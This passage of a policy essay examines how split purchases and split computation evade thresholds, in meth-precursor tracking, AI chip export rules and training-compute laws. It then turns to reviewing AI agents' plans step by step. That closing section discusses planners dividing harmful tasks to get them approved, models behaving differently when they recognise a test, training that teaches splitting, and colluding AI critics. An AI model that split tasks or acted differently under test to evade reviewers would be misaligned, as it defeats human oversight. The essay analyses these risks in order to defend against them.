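However, if a buyer splits an order among four countries and each government approves one component, there are no refusals to share. Even if one government refuses a part, the consultation rule covers only essentially identical exports, so it wouldn't apply to a different part of the same machine. The refusal may still alert an official who receives an application for another part, unless the buyer uses a front company. To catch orders that nobody refused, governments would have to share their approvals too. That would mean exchanging many more records, nearly all about legitimate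 trade.

### A shared counter for cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a common decongestant and the main ingredient in illegal methamphetamine made in the United States. Since 2006, federal law has limited how much a customer may buy in a day and in a month, and has required shops to log sales. A paper log shows only one shop's sales, so a customer can exceed the limits unnoticed by buying from several shops. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) compared two ways states tried to prevent this.

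Most of the states that acted joined a common electronic log, the National Precursor Log Exchange. A clerk enters the customer's identification, and the system blocks the sale if it would take the customer's total purchases across all participating states over the limit. In 2011 the system recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 attempts.

GAO then looked at how many methamphetamine labs, dump sites and pieces of related equipment the police had found in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest.

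| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

Tracking purchases may still have helped, despite these figures. Producers had started to use a new method for making small batches, which would have increased the number of labs anyway. Until 2012, Tennessee's system recorded purchases over the limit but did not block them. Louisiana and Alabama joined the common log in 2010 and 2011, and their reported incidents fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011. But federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for much of 2011, which gave local police less reason to report what they found. The safest conclusion is that tracking was not enough to prevent a large increase in some states.

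Police gave GAO a second explanation for the increase, a practice they call smurfing, in which many people each buy the legal amount and one person collects it all. The shared counter adds up purchases by customer, so it can stop one person from exceeding the limit by visiting several pharmacies. It can't stop smurfing, because each buyer stays within the limit.

The counter makes such schemes more expensive because the organiser has to pay the buyers. A box that cost $7 or less in a shop could sell for $30 to $100. False identification weakens this effect because one person can count as several. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The system had blocked only one of their purchases.

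Blocking sales can also deprive investigators of evidence. Police in Tennessee and Indiana said their earlier systems had let customers exceed the limit and recorded it, which gave officers a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. The new system refuses the sale, so the customer never commits that offence. The common log is still useful once police have a name. One Tennessee task force set an alert for a person it suspected, and that person's next purchase led it to a sale to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

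### A prescription for every purchase

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. If a buyer recruits ten people, each of them then needs a prescription from a doctor, who asks about their health instead of counting the boxes they buy.

Lab incidents fell in both states. Mississippi's had fallen 66% from their peak by 2011, to about 321. Oregon's fell nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, and continued to fall afterwards. GAO used a statistical model to separate the rule's effect from other influences, such as policing and distance from the Mexican border, and found that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in Oregon's rate of incidents. Two other research teams studied the question in 2012 and did not find such a fall. GAO attributes the difference to statistical methods and the date of the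 data.

GAO's estimate calls for some caution, because incidents also fell in every state bordering Oregon between 2005 and 2011, with declines ranging from 76% in California to 94% in Washington. None of these states required a prescription. Incidents also fell by more than half in three of Mississippi's four neighbours, and the shortage of clean-up money affects that comparison.

Missouri offers a better comparison because only some of its towns and counties required prescriptions. From 2010 to 2011, incidents rose by nearly 7% across the state but fell by almost half in the south-eastern area where most communities had adopted the rule. Missouri also had its own clean-up programme, so the loss of federal money should have mattered less. But the communities chose the rule themselves and may have differed from the rest of the state in other ways.

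Evidence about where producers got their supplies also supports the rule. An association of Oregon narcotics officers asked police to trace the pseudoephedrine they found at labs. Whenever police could trace it, it had come from a neighbouring state. The rule seems to have cut off the local supply but not the supply from across the border. Arkansas responded in 2011 by requiring a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or military identity card, and Alabama passed a similar law in 2012 for residents of prescription-only states.

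Part of the burden fell on honest customers. Units sold or prescribed in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, not counting sales at Walmart. Some of the unsold boxes would have gone to labs, and some customers bought theirs in other states. Others presumably switched to another medicine or went without. GAO could not determine how much worse off they were, though it found no substantial increase in doctors' and pharmacists' workload. The benefit was limited because Mexican traffickers continued to supply Oregon with methamphetamine made elsewhere.

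A patient can also split approvals by getting prescriptions from several doctors, none of whom knows about the others. Only a shared record of prescriptions would reveal this. Police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO they knew of no lab that had obtained pseudoephedrine this way.

Another approach is to change the product. By 2014, many pharmacies nationwide sold two brands of pseudoephedrine marketed as "meth-resistant", according to the Tennessee Comptroller (2014). The number of boxes somebody collects matters much less if the medicine is hard to turn into methamphetamine.

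### The price of a common record

A shared record that adds up each person's purchases across sellers has to include everyone in order to catch a few. Nearly all of the 15.5 million pseudoephedrine purchases in 2011 were within the legal limit, and most were probably for people with colds or allergies. Police could search the records through a website, and the software also let pharmacy staff see a customer's past purchases. A clerk only needs to know whether to refuse the sale, so the software could show just a yes or no, which would block the same purchases and reveal less.

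Sharing only suspicions exposes fewer people, but it can be worse for those it affects. Banks may use what they learn under section 314(b) to decide whether to open or keep an account. One bank's mistaken suspicion could therefore make it harder for an innocent person to find another bank, and the confidentiality rules may keep that person from learning why.

A competitor who saw a company's full record of orders would learn who its customers are and how much they buy. A central operator can prevent this by giving sellers only the answer they need, as the NRC's system does with its error message. But the operator then holds everyone's records, so a leak or a corrupt employee there could do more damage than at any one seller.

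A central system can also stop working. In an emergency, the NRC lets a seller that can reach neither the online system nor the regulator accept the buyer's written certification, which the seller must confirm by the end of the next business day. This keeps urgent supplies moving, but a dishonest buyer could exploit it. A system can also lose its funding. Pseudoephedrine manufacturers pay for the common log, and GAO warned that they might not always do so. They have a commercial reason to support it because it helps keep their medicine on sale without a prescription.

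If sellers rely entirely on a central database, one mistake in it can affect them all. In GAO's 2022 test, two sellers accepted a forged licence, but a third order failed. If the sellers had relied on a central database that contained a false licence, all three orders would have gone through. Sellers therefore still need to check buyers themselves.

A shared system that adds up each buyer's purchases across sellers is most justified when the goods have a common unit, few people need them, and failing to notice a large total could be very dangerous. Category 3 radioactive sources meet these conditions better than cold medicine does, yet pharmacies in many US states have such a system and sellers of category 3 sources do not. Machine parts are poorly suited to one because they have no common unit.

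## Counting split chips and computing power in AI rules

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Unlike most machine parts, these chips have a common measure, processing power, which a regulator can add up. A regulator can also count the arithmetic operations used to build a model. AI rules set thresholds for both, and developers and chip buyers can stay below either threshold by splitting up their chips or computation.

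### Many small chips in place of a few large ones

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule tested each chip separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule, adding a second measure to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. The bureau had also learned that some chips below the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

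The revised rule uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled group if it has either:

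- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

Suppose a chip with an area of 800 square millimetres does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

TPP = 300 × 16 = 4,800

Density = 4,800 ÷ 800 = 6.0

The chip is controlled because of its TPP. If the manufacturer divides the design into three equal chips, each has a TPP of only 1,600. But each also has a third of the area, so its density is still 6.0 and it is still controlled. Dividing a chip reduces its performance and area in the same proportion, so a density limit still applies to the smaller chips without anyone having to add up a buyer's orders.

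The protection doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If the manufacturer divided the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,200 and would pass. The buyer would then have to connect more chips, which costs money and slows them down. A lower limit would also have caught more ordinary chips. The bureau tried to spare these in other ways, such as exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

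Density is measured per chip, so it doesn't reflect how many chips a buyer has. A company could still build a very powerful system from enough permitted chips, and regulators would detect this only under a rule that adds up purchases.

### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, would have counted a small buyer's chip purchases together over a year. It extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world but gave small buyers an allowance. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, listed the allowance as 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per end user per calendar year. Buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo did not qualify.

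This was an ordinary aggregation rule that added up each buyer's purchases over a calendar year. A buyer could use up the allowance in any number of shipments, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, equates the limit with about 1,700 advanced chips. Because the rule counted total processing performance (TPP) instead of the number of chips, buyers could not get more computing power by choosing the fastest chips.

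A seller might not know what a buyer had ordered elsewhere, so the rule required buyers to tell the bureau when they reached the limit. It also excluded sales through distributors, which can make it harder to see who ends up with the chips.

A buyer could still have multiplied the allowance by using several companies. Many countries had national quotas for larger orders, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the licensing policy depended on whether a country had used up its quota. But the White House said that purchases under the small-buyer allowance would not count towards the quotas. Ten companies with the same hidden owner could therefore have bought about 17,000 chips without a licence and without using any of the national quota. Because the allowance reset each calendar year, a buyer could also have used one allowance in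 December and the next in January.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, had broader complaints about the rule. It said the government had written the rule without formal consultation and calibrated it poorly (SIA (2025)). In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, so nobody knows how well the allowance would have worked.

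### Chip rules in late 2026

The rules now in force add up chips in two other ways, one of which is a cap on sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where previously they presumed refusal. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. The exporter must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers.

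If American customers have received 100,000 of a chip, Chinese customers can receive up to 50,000 in total. A buyer cannot get around this cap by using front companies, because shipments are counted by product and destination, not by buyer. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit the total computing power that China can import.

The other new rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

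The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. This end-use control has a numerical threshold. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which equals 750 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each.

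Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's work across buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning those networked to work as one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5 million TPP at each of three data centres. If the centres are linked, the total is 15 million and the rule applies. If they belong to unconnected operators, each operator is below the 12 million threshold and may have no reason to know about the others.

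The control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already doing so above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

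Rules based on who controls a company depend on good information about its ownership. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, not limited to chips, that extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own. The bureau suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

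### Adding up the training of a model

Other AI rules count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. For a typical language model, developers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

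The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The Act's introduction says this includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data, fine-tuning, which adapts the model afterwards, and generating synthetic data, which are training examples written by an AI model. The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, generally treat whatever a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model, even after its release. Computation is therefore added up by pre-training run, and earlier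 training counts no matter how long ago it took place.

An invented firm, Lumen, builds a model in three stages.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data for training | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 11 × 10²⁴, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Every stage is below 10²⁵, but the total is above it, so Lumen must notify the Commission. The total is close enough to the threshold that an error in the estimate could change this result. The guidelines let providers choose their own estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

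California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European law, it does not mention synthetic data. If each of Lumen's stages were ten times larger, the stages listed in SB 53 would total 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, but adding the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Lumen could argue that the law does not apply. A regulator could reply that the list may not be complete, because the law only specifies what the total must "include".

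New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on synthetic data from a more powerful one, if the process cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

### When another firm continues the training

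A firm can also modify a model that another firm trained. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the second firm as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares the many businesses that make small adjustments from a provider's obligations.

However, a fixed fraction can miss a series of changes. If three firms modify a model one after another, and each adds 30% to the computing already used, each stays below the one-third threshold. But the total more than doubles, since 1.3³ is about 2.2. The guidelines call the fraction an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide that one of the firms had changed the model enough to become its provider.

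California's law has a similar difficulty. It applies to a developer that has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. If one firm uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and an unrelated firm uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold, but on a plain reading neither firm has used enough to be covered. The law does combine the revenues of affiliated companies, applying its strictest duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

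### What the totals leave out

Training totals exclude the computing used to run a finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to generate each token. Generating 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations, as many as the European threshold for training.

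The totals also don't reflect how efficiently a developer uses computing power. A better training method could let a developer build an equally capable model with half the operations. Giving a model new tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, may make it more capable without further training.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for compute thresholds to work well. A regulator could instead test what each model can do, for example whether it can break into computer networks. The test examines the finished model, so it does not matter how many stages or firms the training was split between. It can also show whether a model is dangerous regardless of its size.

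A developer can estimate training compute before starting, but can test the finished model only after spending most of the money. A test result also depends on how hard the testers try, and they may miss an ability that somebody later brings out with better instructions or more computing time. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Regulators would also need a way to choose which of the many thousands of models to test.

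Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, and not as the only basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take. That seems better than abandoning the measure or relying on it alone. European law already partly does this. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, including test results and the number of users.

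### Asking cloud providers who their customers are

Lumen has the records of all three stages of its training, so a law can require it to add up the operations used. But the authorities then depend on Lumen's honesty. If it rents computers from a different cloud company for each stage, no company sees more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must. It recommends a threshold that changes with the technology, and would require the companies to keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

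The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. US cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. One agency would have received all the reports and could have compared them. A year later, the department had not issued a final rule.

The chip rules have instead placed duties on cloud companies. The January 2025 rule included warning signs for providers whose customers train large models, according to the National Law Review. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant for a licence to send chips to China must list remote users in China and seven other places, and the recipient must screen its customers. The November 2026 rule requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. These measures help each company know its own customers, but they do not create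 a shared total of the computing power a customer uses across several clouds.

A shared total would need to include only the customer's identity and the amount of computing, not the data or the model. But a competitor who saw it could still guess that the customer was preparing a major new model. The total would also be hard to interpret, because a company that rents 10,000 chips may be training a model or using one to answer questions from millions of users, and the rental records may look much the same.

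## Reviewing an AI system's plan that arrives in steps

A cloud company can count the chips a customer rents without learning what the customer is doing with them. Similarly, a person supervising an AI agent can approve each step of a task, such as searching a database, placing an order or sending an e-mail, without knowing what the steps will accomplish together.

### The open agency proposal

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler argued against relying on a single powerful AI agent that plans in private and then acts on its plan. He proposed "open agencies", in which different AI systems draft plans, criticise them and carry them out, and humans can read the plans between these steps. He meant this for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) divides the work into four roles.

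| Role | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Proposing plans | AI systems that compete to write proposals and criticisms |
| Choosing a plan | Humans, advised by AI systems that look for problems |
| Carrying out the plan | Specialised AI agents with limited tasks, budgets and deadlines |
| Overseeing the work | AI systems that check budgets, milestones and legal compliance, and report to humans |

Drexler thinks this arrangement could be safe even if no single system were fully trustworthy. The planner has to describe its plan clearly enough for other systems to follow, so humans can inspect the plan and reject it if it is poorly explained. According to *Role Architectures* (2023), little should depend on any one proposal or action, and humans should be able to revise a plan as results come in. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to a space programme, in which the spacecraft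 reaches the Moon even though nobody understands everything.

Drexler's humans choose between whole plans, which puts them in a better position than a bank clerk. But a plan for a factory might have thousands of steps, and the planner will not have worked out most of them when the humans choose. Somebody has to approve those steps later, and on a large project different people will often approve different kinds of step.

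### How every step can pass

Suppose reviewers approve each step of an AI system's plan if that step is acceptable by itself. They may then approve every step of a plan that all of them would have rejected as a whole.

This can happen deliberately, when the planner or the person instructing it divides the plan to get it approved. AI developers have reported misuse in which someone presented a harmful task as a series of small, harmless-looking ones. The same thing can happen by accident when nobody considers how the steps combine.

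*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives two examples of steps that may cause harm in combination. In the first, which is accidental, an agent reads a confidential database and later e-mails a report to someone outside the company. Either step might be harmless alone, but together they may leak the data. In the second, a financial firm must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent that has seen deal data delegates a task to a trading agent, the firm may breach that barrier even though neither agent has broken a rule individually.

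A commenter on Drexler's 2023 post raised a similar objection, that the system as a whole could go wrong even if its agents were mostly well behaved, for instance because they were all under pressure to win larger budgets. Another commenter replied that any deception would leave a record, and that humans would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them. This reply addresses deception better than accidents, because an accident can result from steps that were all recorded honestly.

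People seem to be less critical of single steps than of plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. The comparison is not quite fair, because most single actions are routine and a user may reject a plan just to change a detail.

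Anthropic also tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers and showing each of them one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its checker, and the testers' own files were not at risk. But every one of these commands was dangerous by itself, and steps that are dangerous only in combination should be even harder to notice.

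### A bus study in fifteen steps

An invented case makes the possible fixes easier to compare. A town asks an AI system to plan a study of its bus service, and the plan includes twelve purchases and three requests for data.

The purchases are twelve passenger counters, one for each of twelve bus routes, at $4,300 each. Staff must ask the finance officer only when spending more than $5,000, so none of the orders goes to the officer, although together they cost $51,600. The planner may have made one order per route simply because the town will install the counters route by route.

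The study team already has journey records for the town's 12,000 travel-card holders, listed by card number without names. The planner asks each of three offices for one more file.

| What the file gives for each card number | Possible values | Average number of people per value |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 60 | 200 |
| Neighbourhood | 100 | 120 |
| Employer | 40 | 300 |

No file contains a name, and each one leaves a typical cardholder hidden among many others, so all three offices approve. But the team can join the files by card number. There are 60 × 100 × 40 = 240,000 combinations of birth year, neighbourhood and employer, and only 12,000 people. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that a cardholder had one to themselves would be:

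(1 − 1/240,000)¹¹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

Anyone who knew these three facts about a colleague could usually find that colleague's journeys. With only the first two files, the chance of finding them would be about 14%. Real people cluster in certain neighbourhoods and jobs, so the true figures would differ, but the third office would still be approving something much more revealing than its own file.

### A running total

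The purchases are the easy part of the plan to check. If the town adds up spending across the plan, the second order brings the total to $8,600, and the finance officer has to review it. She can then approve a budget for all twelve counters or ask the supplier for a bulk discount. After that, the software only has to compare each new order with the budget.

Kaptein and colleagues describe how such a check could work, but they present no experiments with it. In their design, software intercepts each action before the agent takes it and keeps a short list of facts about the task so far, such as the number of steps, whether a human has approved anything, and the highest sensitivity of the data involved. The software updates the list after each step, so it need not reread the whole history.

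*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system with a cruder total, in which an agent must review its results after ten tool calls (uses of an outside program) or five minutes of work in one session. Many small actions can therefore trigger a review that no single action would. But the agent does this review just before it reports back, when it may already have spent the money.

The reviewer also has to choose a linking key and a window, as a bank does. The total should follow the plan, including any work the planner delegates. It should also follow the department that asked for the work, because the counters could arrive as twelve small plans. The AI system itself would be a poor key, because the town may use the same model for its parks and schools. The window should be as long as the project, because a bus study may last six months and a total that restarts with every session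 would miss most of it.

Permissions can't be added up like money, but they can create a risk in combination. An agent that can both read customer records and e-mail outsiders, for example, can leak the records. The reviewer therefore needs a list of the permissions an agent holds at the same time. The list stays short if the software withdraws each permission once the agent has finished the step that needed it.

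A running total does not help with the three data files. They contain 36,000 entries, but three copies of the birth-year file would contain just as many and reveal no more than one copy. One of the sample rules from Kaptein and colleagues has the same weakness. When an agent is about to send data outside the organisation, the rule calculates a score by dividing the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. If the town rates each file 2 out of 10, the score is 0.2 after the first file and still 0.2 after the third, unless someone gives the joined file its own rating.

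### A rule against dividing steps to avoid review

A rule for when to review several steps as one could depend on purpose, like the US offence of structuring, or mainly on effect, like the European procurement directive. The European model suits AI plans better because the reviewer does not have to decide what the planner intended. Steps would count as one if the undivided step would have needed a review and the planner has no good reason for dividing it. For example, working route by route is a good reason to install the counters in twelve stages, but hardly a good reason to buy them in twelve orders.

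Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that uses a small-scale version of this rule, treating a chain of linked commands as a single action. That works when the commands arrive together, but applying the rule to orders that arrive weeks apart also requires keeping a running total.

The threat of prison may deter a person from splitting deposits, but it has no obvious equivalent for software. A reviewer can, however, easily reject a plan and ask for another, and the town can stop using a planner that keeps dividing its orders. It should avoid training the planner on its reviewers' approvals alone. If small orders pass more often than large ones, the training will reward small orders, and the planner may learn to split large orders even if no one intended it.

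A reviewer can also test how an AI planner responds to different limits, which would be impossible with a bank customer. Economists who study procurement have to wait for a government to change a threshold, but the town could run its planner 50 times with a $5,000 limit and 50 times with a $10,000 limit. If the typical order rose from $4,300 to $8,600, or from one counter to two, the limit would be influencing how the planner divides its purchases. This would not prove a bad motive, because the planner might only be avoiding delays, as many officials do. Under a rule based on effects, though, it would be enough reason to review the orders together.

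### A stated end use for each step

An end-use rule would require the planner to state the purpose of each step. The reviewer would then check that the purpose fits both the step and the rest of the plan.

In the bus study, the planner might say it needs birth years to chart bus use by age, neighbourhoods to map coverage, and employers to estimate commuter demand. Each reason is sensible, so a reviewer who checks each request against its own reason will probably approve all three. The problem appears only when somebody asks what the team will do with the files together.

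If the answer is "nothing", the team does not need the card numbers. The card office could match each file with the journeys itself and send back three tables of totals, which nobody could join. If the team wants to combine the files, perhaps to study older commuters from the edge of town, the reviewer can decide whether that is worth the loss of privacy. The question is useful even if the planner never meant to identify anyone.

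Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose intent compilation, which turns a loosely expressed human purpose into documents that people can inspect and that bind the AI system. For the bus study, such a document might include the rule that the team must not be able to look up one person's journeys. Reviewers could then test the combined files against that rule instead of relying on someone to think of the question.

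Merely recording a purpose is a much weaker safeguard. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent with a purpose, but their sample rule only checks that the field is filled in. An agent registered for "transport research" could make all three data requests. Khan's network showed that a stated use offers little protection when nobody compares it with the facts.

An agent's explanations can also mislead its reviewer. Anthropic therefore withholds them from its checker, which sees only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker still missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

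A reviewer could use both an end-use rule, which requires reasons, and Anthropic's approach, which hides them. The reviewer would first work out what the steps would make possible, then read the planner's reasons to see whether they account for all of it. In the bus study, the reviewer would find in the first stage that the files can identify people, and none of the planner's three reasons would explain why they need to.

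### One record for every reviewer

If each office knows about only one of the three files, nobody can ask how they will be used together. The town therefore needs a record that shows every reviewer what the others have approved and refused. If the housing office declines to provide neighbourhoods, the planner might innocently request them from the library, which should know that another office has already refused.

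Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared ledger of the sensitive data each agent has used and the tasks it has delegated. Enforcing the rule that separates a firm's advisers from its traders depends on this ledger, because one agent's history does not show what information the other has.

Delegation can hide where a request came from, much as Khan's network hid its customers behind middlemen. When one Claude agent gives work to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if the user wrote them. Anthropic therefore checks the work at the handover, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it, and again when the results come back.

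If everyone could read the record, a reviewer on the trading side of the financial firm would learn about the pending deals by opening it. The firm could instead let one central reviewer read the whole record and send the others only a warning when a step conflicts with an earlier one, much as the nuclear regulator's licence system does for sellers.

People may also fail to use the record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what a person needs to keep in mind when approving an agent's actions, including the overall plan, the agent's goals, its progress and everything it has done so far. It argues that current interfaces are not designed to support this much memory and attention. If five officials share a record, each may assume another has reviewed the whole plan, so the town would do better to make one of them responsible for reviewing it.

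### What a reviewer can demand

A reviewer can refuse to let any work begin until the AI system has produced its whole plan. A bank cannot make a customer list next year's deposits in advance with a reason for each, and the licensing officials who dealt with Iraq's steel tubes never received a specification for the whole gun. The reviewer can also question the planner about the plan and ask other AI systems for criticisms or alternatives. Software can then block any action that is not in the plan.

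People do not always read a plan carefully, even when they have it. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It also mentions a company system in which engineers had to approve each plan before the AI wrote any code. They approved 82% of the plans. Many were presumably good, so the approval rate doesn't show how carefully the engineers read them.

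*Waypoint* adds that a list of steps does not show which ones rest on guesses, and recommends that plans state their assumptions and sources. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read a long display of an agent's steps.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch errors in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants each worked on six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

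The participants fixed half of the hidden faults in tasks that came right after they saw a check fail, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning soon loses its effect. If so, a plan reviewer should get the warning when making the decision. For example, the third office could see a note that two others have already released files with the same card numbers.

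Time also seems to matter. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this does not prove that slower reading finds more faults. The tasks were also easier to review than those in the bus study, because each participant had all the relevant code on one screen.

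### Where the comparison with banks and customs breaks down

A long run of deposits just below $10,000 is suspicious because most customers have no reason to make one, but nearly every AI plan consists of small steps. If 95% of harmful plans and 95% of harmless ones arrive in small steps, a reviewer can't use that format to tell them apart. Drexler recommends keeping the stakes of each step low, so a planner that follows his safety advice will produce plans that look like splitting. Reviewers can still look for odd divisions, such as twelve orders to one supplier on the same day, but they will have to ignore the mere fact that a plan is divided.

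Purpose is also harder to establish for a machine than for a person. Prosecutors can use what a customer told a teller or what an exporter wrote in an e-mail. A planner can produce a written reason for every step, but that reason may not describe what led it to propose the step. Running the planner again under different limits gives better evidence, provided it does not detect that it is being tested.

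A more serious difficulty is that the planner may understand combinations of steps that the reviewer does not. Malaysia's nuclear specialists struggled to identify centrifuge parts from photographs, even though they knew what a centrifuge was. An AI planner might combine steps in a way no human has thought of, and then even a complete plan with honest reasons could mislead its reviewers.

Drexler proposes having other AI systems look for problems. He argues that these critics are unlikely to conspire with the planner if they are numerous, differ from one another and have few ways to communicate, since a single honest critic could expose the scheme. That is a reasonable argument against a conspiracy, but critics can also fail together without conspiring. Critics with the same blind spots will tend to miss the same harmful combinations, as would two bank checks that both look at patterns of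 payments.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists similarity between systems among the conditions that make collusion easier, but his *Role Architectures* suggests that similar roles may need only different instructions to the same model. That would be cheap, but it would leave the planner and its critics with much the same knowledge. A town that wants to avoid this similarity would have to pay for critics trained by different companies.

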